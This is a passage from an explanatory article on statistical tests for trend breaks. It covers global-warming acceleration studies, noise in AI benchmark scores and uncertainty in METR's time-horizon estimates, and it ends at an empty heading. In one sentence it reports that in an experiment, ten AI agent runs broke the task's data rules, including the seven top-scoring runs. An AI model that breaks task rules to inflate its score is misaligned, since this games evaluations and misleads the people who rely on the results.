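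A Bayesian changepoint model gives a probability distribution for the date of each break instead of a single best estimate. Cahill and colleagues started by assuming that breaks were equally likely at any time in the record, then estimated the dates, slopes and noise together from the data. They chose the number of breaks with a criterion similar to AIC, and all four of the records they used gave three breaks, in about 1912, 1940 and 1970. Attempts to fit a fourth failed because the estimate of its date did not converge. When Rahmstorf and colleagues updated the analysis with data to 2016, the last break in the HadCRUT record was in 1975, with a 95% range of 1971 to 1979. Warming went from roughly zero to its modern rate at that point, and even with four decades of later data the date is uncertain by several years.

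Cahill and colleagues also checked whether their model could detect a pause. They replaced the temperatures after 1998 with simulated ones that had no upward trend and ran the model again, 100 times in all. In 92% of the runs, it found a fourth break after 1998. This is good evidence that warming had not stopped, although finding a fourth break in this model is a different standard from passing a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

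The temperature record rules out a complete stop in warming much more firmly than a partial slowdown. If the rate of warming had halved in 1998, the change in rate would have been only about 1.6 standard errors by 2014, assuming a scatter of 0.1 °C and a baseline from 1970. A test for a break at that exact date would detect it about a third of the time, and a test that had to search for the date would detect it about a tenth of the time.

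### How large a surge would have to be

By 2023, then the hottest year on record, the debate had shifted to whether warming was speeding up. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, fitted joined and separate lines to four temperature records and found no break after the 1970s. They then calculated how large a surge would have to be for the test to detect it.

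In the HadCRUT record from 1970, the strongest candidate for a break was 2012, when the slope rose 53%, from 0.019 °C a year to 0.029. The increase has a standard error of 0.0065, so it is about 1.5 standard errors. For a date fixed in advance, the threshold for significance would be 2.007 standard errors. To find the threshold for a date chosen by searching the record, Beaulieu and colleagues simulated 100,000 series with no break and recorded the largest change in each, measured in standard errors. The resulting threshold was 3.108, about twice the observed value. To reach that threshold, the slope after 2012 would have had to be 0.039 °C a year, an increase of 107%.

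The test would still detect a true increase of that size only about half the time. By the reasoning in the previous section, the increase would have to be about 137% for the test to have 80% power.

The test is two-sided, so the same threshold applies to a slowdown. For a 107% fall, the trend after 2012 would have had to turn slightly negative. Even if warming had stopped for 11 years, the result would not have been significant.

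Smaller changes become detectable as more years of data accumulate. For a surge that began in 2010, the smallest detectable increase is 84% with data to 2024, 58% with data to 2030 and 39% with data to 2040. For a surge that began in 2015, with only nine years of data to 2024, it is 133%.

Beaulieu and colleagues also fitted the full record with a model that treated the errors in neighbouring years as independent. The fitted model had extra breaks in 2000 and 2012. But the errors left over from the fit were strongly correlated, so the assumption of independence was wrong and the model's breaks can't be trusted.

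The 2023 temperature was above the 95% prediction interval in all four records, but none of them showed a recent break. A single extreme year is weak evidence that the slope of a trend has changed, and so is a single disappointing AI model.

### A break near the end of the data

Most people who ask about AI progress want to know about the last few months, where the standard tests are weakest. The sup-F test usually leaves out the first and last 15% of the data as possible break dates, because a line through two or three points can have almost any slope. If the search included those dates, the largest *F* would often come from the end of the data by chance. Beaulieu and colleagues left out 10%, so their search couldn't place a break in the last five years. With 13 AI models released two months apart, a search that leaves out 15% couldn't place a break in roughly the last four months.

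Andrews published a test for this case in 2003, which Hansen also explains. The analyst takes the last *m* points and measures their distances from a line fitted to all the data. The test statistic *S* is the amount of squared error that a separate line through those distances would remove. If *m* is small, the usual formulas for the distribution of *S* don't work, so the test compares it with the past. It calculates the same statistic for every run of *m* consecutive points in the earlier data. If there are *n* earlier points,

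$$p = \frac{\text{number of earlier runs with a statistic at least as large as } S}{n-m+1}$$

This test works even if the errors don't follow a bell curve. The difficulty for AI is that there are few earlier runs to compare with the recent one. With 3 recent models, each run is three consecutive models, and 13 earlier models contain only 11 such runs, so the p-value moves in steps of 9 percentage points. It is below 5% only when it is zero, which means the recent run is more extreme than every earlier one. That would happen by chance at least one time in 12, so the real false-alarm rate is more than 8%. Getting it down to 5% would take at least 21 earlier models.

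Hansen's example also shows how easily a significant result can appear when several tests are run. He tested the last three years of US growth data with forecasts from one to eight quarters ahead. Seven of the eight p-values were above 0.05, and the one for three quarters ahead was 0.02. A version of the test that adjusts for correlated errors gave a p-value of 0.29 for the same forecast, and Hansen concluded that there was no sign of a break.

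Another approach, the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, adds up forecast errors. The analyst forecasts each new point from a line fitted only to earlier points, and divides the forecast error by its standard deviation. If nothing has changed, the sum of *k* such errors has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √*k*. If the trend slows, the errors become mostly negative and the sum drifts downwards, even if no single point looks unusual.

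*Remarks on the acceleration of global warming and the imminent breach* (Reschenhofer, 2026) applied sums of this kind to monthly temperatures, counting backwards from the present. In the largest model, which includes recent temperatures, El Niño and sunspots, the evidence for an acceleration was significant at the 5% level as long as the sum didn't go back beyond 2012. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only faster warming. Reschenhofer admits that choosing one side is already a form of data snooping (using the data to decide what to test), since earlier studies of the same temperatures had suggested an acceleration. Running a one-sided test for an AI slowdown because the latest model was disappointing would also be data snooping.

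None of these tests corrects for repeating the test after every release. If the old trend line is known and the analyst applies the ordinary 5% threshold to the running sum each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five releases, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. The chance approaches 100% if the analyst keeps testing indefinitely.

In 1996 the econometricians Chu, Stinchcombe and White proposed a solution, which is to replace the fixed threshold with a boundary that rises over time. The analyst first needs a stretch of data in which the trend was stable. After that, the test can run on every new point, and the probability of a false alarm stays below 5% over the whole life of the monitoring. A simple boundary of this kind, for errors *w* that are independent and have been divided by their standard deviation, raises the alarm when

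$$\left|\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\right| > \sqrt{(k+1)\,\bigl(5.99 + \ln(k+1)\bigr)}$$

After five releases the sum has to reach 6.8, compared with 4.4 for a single test.

The extra protection makes detection slower. In the previous section's example of a halved pace with releases every two months, a single test has 96% power after ten months. If monitoring starts at the break, this boundary has about 60% power after ten months and about 90% after a year. If monitoring has already been running for a year when the slowdown begins, the sum includes a year of noise from before the slowdown, and reaching 80% power takes about 14 months. For someone who intends to check every new model anyway, a few extra months seems a reasonable delay.

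Correcting for repeated testing delayed detection much longer for temperature. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) tested for acceleration in data ending in 1990, then added one month at a time until 2025, for 432 tests on each record. Without the correction, NASA's record shows a significant acceleration from March 2016. With it, the acceleration isn't significant until September 2023. Two other records have delays of six to seven years, and the remaining two never reach significance. If warming really did speed up in 2013 or 2014, the uncorrected test on NASA's record detected the change within about three years. But in 2016 nobody could have distinguished that result from the false alarms that such frequent testing produces.

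### Removing noise with a known cause

The tests described so far count every departure from the trend as unexplained, though some of the noise in global temperature has known causes. El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, raises the global average for a year or so. Volcanic eruptions lower it, and the sun's output varies slightly over an 11-year cycle. Scientists measure all of these separately.

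Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, estimated the three effects and subtracted them. They first drew a smooth curve through the temperatures, using a window of about 20 years, and used the deviations from that curve to estimate how strongly each factor affects temperature and after what delay. They subtracted those effects, drew a new curve through the adjusted data, and repeated the process until the estimates stabilized. Then they applied the same break test as Beaulieu and colleagues, with the same allowance for searching.

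The test still found no break in the unadjusted data, even with 2024 included. In all five adjusted records, it found a break in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence. The rate of warming rose from about 0.2 °C per decade before the break to between 0.34 and 0.42 °C after it. Foster explains in Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* that researchers already agreed the rate was higher but "we couldn't prove that statistically."

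Rahmstorf and Foster, with a third author, had earlier found no acceleration in the data to 2016. By their later estimate, the faster warming had begun two or three years before then. They had noted in 2017 that future temperatures might reveal an acceleration from around 2014. Their earlier result correctly described the evidence available, but anyone who took it to mean that the trend was unchanged would probably have been wrong.

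The new result depends heavily on the adjustment. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but points out that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact. The estimated effect of El Niño has its own error, and some natural variation remains in the data. Leaving out that uncertainty makes the result look more certain than it is. Foster and Rahmstorf accept that they may not have removed all of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024. When they dropped both years, only two of the five records still showed a break with 95% confidence.

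Reschenhofer is more sceptical about the extra variables. The analyst has to choose the delays, the shape of the trend and the type of noise, and each choice could produce a significant result by chance. Sunspots never significantly improved his own models, and El Niño added little once the model included the previous few months' temperatures. He could reject steady warming at the 10% level fairly easily, but says that reaching 5% or 1% took "a few lucky choices". He still thinks that warming is accelerating. The statistician Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 paper, was less sure in Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

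Vera-Valdés shows most clearly how much adjusting for El Niño and the solar cycle changes the result. With both in the model, three of the five temperature records show a significant acceleration after the correction for repeated testing. Without them, none of the 2,160 tests on the same five records is significant for either of the two main trend shapes.

He also shows that a break test can't establish that anything happened on the date it reports. If warming has been speeding up gradually, a test for a sudden break will still reject a constant rate and give a date. Foster and Rahmstorf rejected steady warming with a smooth curve as well as with a sudden break, but the curve puts the current rate at 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade, well below the estimate from the break model. The evidence that the rate has changed is therefore stronger than the evidence for when it changed or by how much. *The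 kinematics of global warming* (2026), which uses a more flexible trend, also finds a recent acceleration.

Instead of adjusting a noisy measure, researchers can choose a less noisy one. In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions to the 2024 paper, one scientist noted that an increase in the Earth's heating rate was already visible in satellite and ocean measurements, because they vary less from year to year than surface temperature does.

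For AI, halving the scatter would cut the time needed to detect a given slowdown by about 37%, according to the formula in the previous section. Some of the scatter has causes that an analyst could record, such as the number of attempts a model was allowed, its access to tools, or the version of the index. Foster and Rahmstorf estimated three effects and their delays from 75 years of monthly data, but Epoch AI's line for reasoning models has only 13 points. Estimating several adjustments from those points would leave little information about the trend. It would be safer to measure each effect separately, for example by testing one model many times while changing a single setting.

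## Run-to-run variation in benchmark scores

An unchanged model can score several percentage points higher or lower when it repeats the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from real projects. They used two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and feed back the results) and two settings for randomness, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Comparing a bad run of one model with a good run of its successor could therefore suggest progress where there was none, and comparing a good run with a bad one could hide real progress.

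### The standard error of one score

A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions its makers could have written, and a model's answers are a sample of the answers it could have given. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explained how to calculate the error from both, and recommended reporting it with every score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

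$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A benchmark score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points on a test with 500 questions and 7.3 points on a test with 30. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 76.5% to 83.5% on the longer test and from 66% to 94% on the shorter one.

The quantity *p*(1−*p*), which is 0.16 here, is the variance of a single result. If *x* is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, the variance has two parts:

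$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[x(1-x)]$$

Part of the variation in scores comes from the choice of questions and part from randomness in the answers. If a model always gets the same 80% of questions right, its score never changes when it repeats the test, but a different set of similar questions might give it 78% or 82%. If it instead has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score varies from run to run and the choice of questions has no effect. The standard error on 500 questions is 1.8 points in both cases, and real models are somewhere between the two.

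The choice of questions isn't always a source of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to know the answers to only those questions. Claims about AI progress are usually about general ability, so they need to allow for error from both the choice of questions and run-to-run variation.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. If the questions come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m*−1)*ρ*). MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller calculated a standard error of 1.62 points for it, compared with 0.86 from the simple formula.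 That implies a correlation of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions give about the same precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one.

### Comparing two models

Suppose one model's true accuracy is 79% and another's is 81%, and they answer separate samples of questions. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two models' variances. For 80% power at the 5% level, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors, as in the earlier calculations, so each model needs

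$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 2 \times 0.16}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}300$$

questions. With only 500 questions each, the smallest gap the test could detect with 80% power is 7.1 points.

It is much better to give both models the same questions and subtract one result from the other, question by question. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Running every question *K* times and averaging the results reduces the randomness in the answers. Miller's formula for detecting a gap of *δ*, if both models' answers are equally random, becomes

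$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,(\omega^2 + 2\sigma^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

Here *ω*² is how much the gap between the two models' chances of success varies from question to question, and *σ*² is the average variance of one model's answers to a single question. The table gives the number of questions needed to detect a 2-point gap around 80% accuracy, assuming the two models' chances of success correlate at 0.8 across questions.

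| Method | Random answers cause half the variance | Random answers cause a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, one run | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Separate questions, ten runs | 3,500 | 4,900 |
| Same questions, one run | 3,800 | 2,500 |
| Same questions, ten runs | 940 | 1,100 |

Pairing and repetition work best together because they remove different parts of the error. Wang reports a similar pattern for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, with unpaired results and one answer per problem, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant. Either pairing the results or averaging repeated answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

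Pairing requires each model's result on every question, so it can't be done with only the overall percentages from two launch announcements. Pairing also doesn't make a very small benchmark precise enough to detect small gaps. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point gap. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9, when its assumptions give 1/12. Correcting this lowers the number of questions to about 730, which is still more than many benchmarks have. Wang notes that Terminal-Bench, a leading test of AI agents, has fewer than 100.

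### How much repeated runs help

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with two prompts and five runs for each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so the later runs added little. Even an unlimited number of runs would narrow the confidence interval around a score by only 14% for the median model, and 23% at most. An analyst who treated five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results would get an interval about half as wide as it should be.

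Wang, by contrast, finds that randomness in models' answers usually causes more error than the choice of questions. The two results are compatible because Wang compares pairs of models, which removes most of the variation due to question difficulty, so randomness makes up more of what remains. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks its next word), which makes repeated answers more alike.

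Both kinds of error are worst on small mathematics tests. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices a model makes. The tests included AIME'24, which has 30 questions, and AMC'23, which has 40. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, although many figures in its later ten-run results are lower.

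One of the models, a small version of DeepSeek's R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The simple formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for one run. Subtracting the run-to-run variance from the total variance leaves a standard error of 6.7 points from the choice of questions, which more runs cannot reduce. Averaging ten runs, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend for such small tests, would cut the total standard error only from 8.3 points to 6.9.

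Ten runs were still enough to cast doubt on some published improvements. The developers of OpenRS, three models trained from that version of R1, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models on AIME'24 and found average scores of 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of the three was significantly better than the model they were trained from.

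SWE-bench Verified has more tasks, so its scores are steadier. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement would take 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement would take 36. These figures apply only to the benchmark's 500 tasks. Devstral-2, the strongest model they tested, solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold, and its standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points. The choice of tasks adds about 1.9 points of error to that score, so 36 runs could show that one agent is better on SWE-bench Verified without showing that it is better at software engineering.

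Setting the temperature to zero may not remove the randomness. In theory the model then always picks its most likely next word, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change which word that is. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then phrased the next step differently. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Across the experiment, scores were no steadier at temperature zero. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the lower temperature also cut the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so changing the setting to reduce noise would have changed what the test measured.

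A real improvement can be hard to see in a single run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had AI agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result by how often the program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. They ran three agents on two models, 52 times per pairing. The standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107, larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six pairings' averages, 0.0095. When they moved the agents to a larger model from the same family, the average score rose by 0.0091. This improvement was 7.1 standard errors from zero, yet the smaller model scored higher in 28% of comparisons between one run of each model.

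### What repetition can't fix

Some errors are the same on every run. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with Bjarnason and colleagues' own minimal scaffold but only 34.9% with the other scaffold, R2E-Gym, a gap far larger than any difference between runs. An analyst can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because DeepSWE-preview did slightly better with R2E-Gym, which its developers had used in training.

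Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and found that scores on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points. Scores also fell when they limited answer length, because models ran out of space before finishing. If a testing organisation raises that limit halfway through a series, later models will get higher scores for a reason unrelated to their ability.

Many benchmarks use an AI model to grade the answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that repeating the grading changed 13.6% of verdicts on average. Many of these changes cancel out in the overall score. On a 100-question test, if changes in either direction are equally likely, two gradings of the same answers would typically differ by about 3.7 points. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared grader noise with the error from having a limited set of prompts. With Gemini as the grader, the data could not separate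 six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on the benchmark Arena-Hard, or four of nine on AlpacaEval. Removing the grader's noise left both counts the same. Repeated grading also can't remove a grader's consistent bias, such as a preference for a certain style of answer.

A benchmark's answer key may also contain errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 84% on that set.

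Repeating a benchmark can inflate scores if developers publish only their best result. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of ten runs is on average 2.3 points above the model's true score. Developers can also test several private versions of a model and release the one that scored highest. Yang and Chen studied how much of a published lead this practice could explain in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026). They examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model was better than the model ranked just below it, and found that 391 lacked statistical support even before they considered selection.

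Cheating is a particular problem for a series that keeps only record scores. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding the 10 runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly affected the differences between the averages. If an analyst had missed the rule-breaking, later agents that followed the rules would have had to beat 0.8293 to appear in the series, and progress would have seemed to stop.

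### Single tries and consistent success

A model that can solve a problem may not solve it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average was 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

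Much of that drop follows from requiring four successes instead of one. A model with a 97% chance on each of four independent attempts gets all four right 89% of the time. The lower figure is useful to someone who needs a reliable system, and it spreads out models that are bunched together near 100%. But it isn't necessarily better for detecting a change in the trend. Near 97%, one extra point of single-try accuracy adds about 3.7 points to the chance of four successes in a row. If the attempts are independent, the standard error grows by about the same factor, from 0.7 points for 544 single questions to 2.7 points for 136 families.

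A series should also not switch between the two measures, because they give different scores. A series that used single tries until 2025 and consistent success afterwards would show a drop of about 11 points for the same top models.

### How the noise enters a trend

When every model in a series takes the same test, an unusually hard sample of questions lowers every score and hardly changes the slope. Randomness in the answers differs between models, so it adds to the scatter around the trend line. A new scaffold or a longer answer limit can shift every later score and look like a break in the trend.

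Accuracy has a ceiling, so an analyst looking for a constant rate of progress needs a scale without one. A common choice is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

$$\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\theta) \approx \frac{\mathrm{SE}(p)}{p(1-p)}$$

The simplest item-response models measure ability on this scale. Dividing by *p*(1−*p*) has little effect in the middle of the range but greatly enlarges errors near the top.

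| Accuracy | Standard error on 500 questions (points) | The same error in logits | A one-point error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 98% | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The error in a benchmark score, measured in percentage points, shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, so a chart of raw scores makes the measurements look more precise. But the error in estimated ability nearly triples between 80% and 98% accuracy. If this error were the only source of scatter, detecting a given slowdown would take twice as long, because the wait grows with scatter to the power 2/3. An error of fixed size in points, such as one from a change of grader, affects estimated ability about eight times as much at 98% as at 80%. On a 30-question test, going from 29 correct answers to 30 raises the estimated ability from 3.4 logits to infinity.

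Mistakes in the answer key can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose a model series improves by one logit a year, so that its true accuracy rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. If 16% of the answers in the key are wrong and the models never match them, the reported scores are 42%, 61%, 74%, 80% and 82%. An analyst who converts those scores to logits without knowing about the mistakes would find a gain of 0.79 in the first year and 0.16 in the fourth, an apparent slowdown of 80%. Repeating the tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

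## Error bars on one model's time horizon

A time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, but the estimate for a single model is much less precise than most benchmark scores. METR's first published horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval spans 3.5 doublings, 2.1 above the estimate and 1.4 below it. If horizons double every four months, that is 14 months of progress.

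Thomas Kwa (2026), one of the method's main authors, writes in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that he can't tell whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. How much this uncertainty affects detecting a change in the trend depends on whether other models' estimates have the same error.

### From passes and failures to hours

METR introduced a suite of 228 tasks in January 2026. The shortest 66 take a person a few seconds each. Another 157 come from HCAST, which covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The remaining five are research-engineering problems from RE-Bench that take an expert about eight hours each.

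METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate the average. METR researcher David Rein explains in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that making good use of failed attempts would require more people per task. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

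The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results. Alexander Barry sets out the formula in his March 2026 note on modelling assumptions for METR. The probability that a model passes a task of length *t* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes *β* about 0.6. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third, so predicted success is 60% on six-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

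A model with a 12-hour horizon may reliably pass some 12-hour tasks and reliably fail others. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon estimate therefore depends heavily on which tasks happen to be in the suite.

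Some tasks are close variants of each other, and METR groups these into 79 families. It divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of four similar tasks counts as much as two unrelated ones. Without this weighting, a model good at one kind of problem could get credit for it up to 20 times.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random, with replacement, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It then recalculates the weights, fits the curve again and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks and the randomness of the model's answers, but not from possible errors in the human times or the shape of the curve.

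### Few tasks near the horizon

Tasks that a model almost always passes or almost always fails reveal little about where its success rate crosses 50%. The suite in the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), had 170 tasks, but only 14 took a human between one and four hours, the range that the best models' horizons moved through during most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and failed every attempt at the six tasks of two to four hours. The fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes.

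Kwa accepts that the sample is small. METR chose quality over quantity because long tasks are very expensive to build and time, and he thinks the original number of tasks was enough to measure a trend over several years. By January 2026, however, he considered the shortage of tasks longer than two hours a growing problem.

METR moved to the larger suite later that month. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file as of October 2026, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4.9 hours with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The extra tasks hardly changed the estimate, but they shrank the interval from 3.5 doublings to 1.9.

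Critics also objected that HCAST's developers had published short descriptions of its tasks, so AI companies could train on similar problems. Kwa largely concedes the point. Companies can use any automatically graded task for training, and he says it is hard to build graded tasks that don't overstate real-world performance. If companies began training more heavily on such tasks, horizons would rise faster than general ability, and the chart would show a speed-up.

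### Recalculating Claude Opus 4.6

When Barry wrote his note, Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its estimate also depended more on the assumptions behind the curve than any other model's, because its horizon was so close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

One of those assumptions was a penalty on large values of *β*, called regularization, which METR's software included by mistake until 3 March 2026. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. Flattening the curve raises a strong model's estimated 50% horizon, because most of the tasks it attempts are shorter than its horizon, and lowers the estimate for a weak model, because most of its tasks are longer. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

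The corrected curve is still sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. Failing a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success reduces the log-likelihood ten times as much as failing one with a 50% chance. A shallower curve reduces this penalty, so these failures flatten the fit. Barry tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the model's results were now strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

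He also tried eleven other ways to fit the success rates, and their 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5. The version that best predicted results on unseen task families uses the same slope, *β*, for every model, and its horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicted better than METR's method on 11 of their 12 measures, so there is a good case for preferring the lower figure.

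Barry then left out the 34 tasks whose statements and solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time, and the success rate on three others rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. Barry suspects that the model is simply good at this type of optimisation problem, and that the result shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

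The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times are especially likely to be overestimates, because an upward error can put a task among the longest. Capping the human times at 8 hours lowers recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

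A second method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds known amounts of extra noise to the human times and measures how the horizon changes. It then extends that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6, the estimate is 7 hours 38 minutes. This is rough, because doubling the existing noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

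The table converts these results into doublings, and into months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Fall in doublings | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min | – | – |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | 10–11 h | 0.2 | 0.6–0.9 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes passed | 9 h | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Same *β* for every model | 8 h 20 min | 0.5 | 2.1 |
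| Noise correction | 7 h 38 min | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1.2 | 4.7 |

Every change lowers the estimate. The effects overlap, so adding them would overstate the total, but private tasks and the noise correction are enough to lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 almost to the bottom of its published interval. Barry still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions.

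### The people who set the human times

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart has deeper faults. METR found the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks and had about three successful times per task. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed, so most would have earned more by working slowly. They were also unfamiliar with the code. On a set of problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR hired.

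The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Witkin points out that in the original study no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

Kwa agrees that top engineers would be faster and that the tasks differ from real work in many ways. He thinks METR's choices about timing were reasonable and that consistency mattered most. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be 2.3 doublings too high, but the slope of the trend and the date of any break would be the same.

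Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be so uniform, because specialists might save much more time on a long task than on a short one. In that case, the lengths of the longest tasks are overestimated the most, and horizons have grown more slowly than the chart shows. Kwa responds that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Even if the longest tasks were overestimated fourfold relative to the shortest, the long-run slope would be only about 18% too steep.

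Kwa's defence is good for the long-run trend but much weaker for a recent change of pace. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the longest horizon rose from about one hour to about five, which is 2.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated the human time for five-hour tasks by a factor of two relative to one-hour tasks, the true rise would be only 1.3 doublings, and the measured slope would be about 75% too steep. Kwa passes on a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no measured human time, so a systematic error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

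*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changes them by a factor of 2.3. None of these changes the doubling time by as much as 10%.

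ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short, and true growth has been faster than the chart shows. Witkin is concerned about a bias in the opposite direction, and the public data aren't enough to tell which bias is larger.

### Errors that models share

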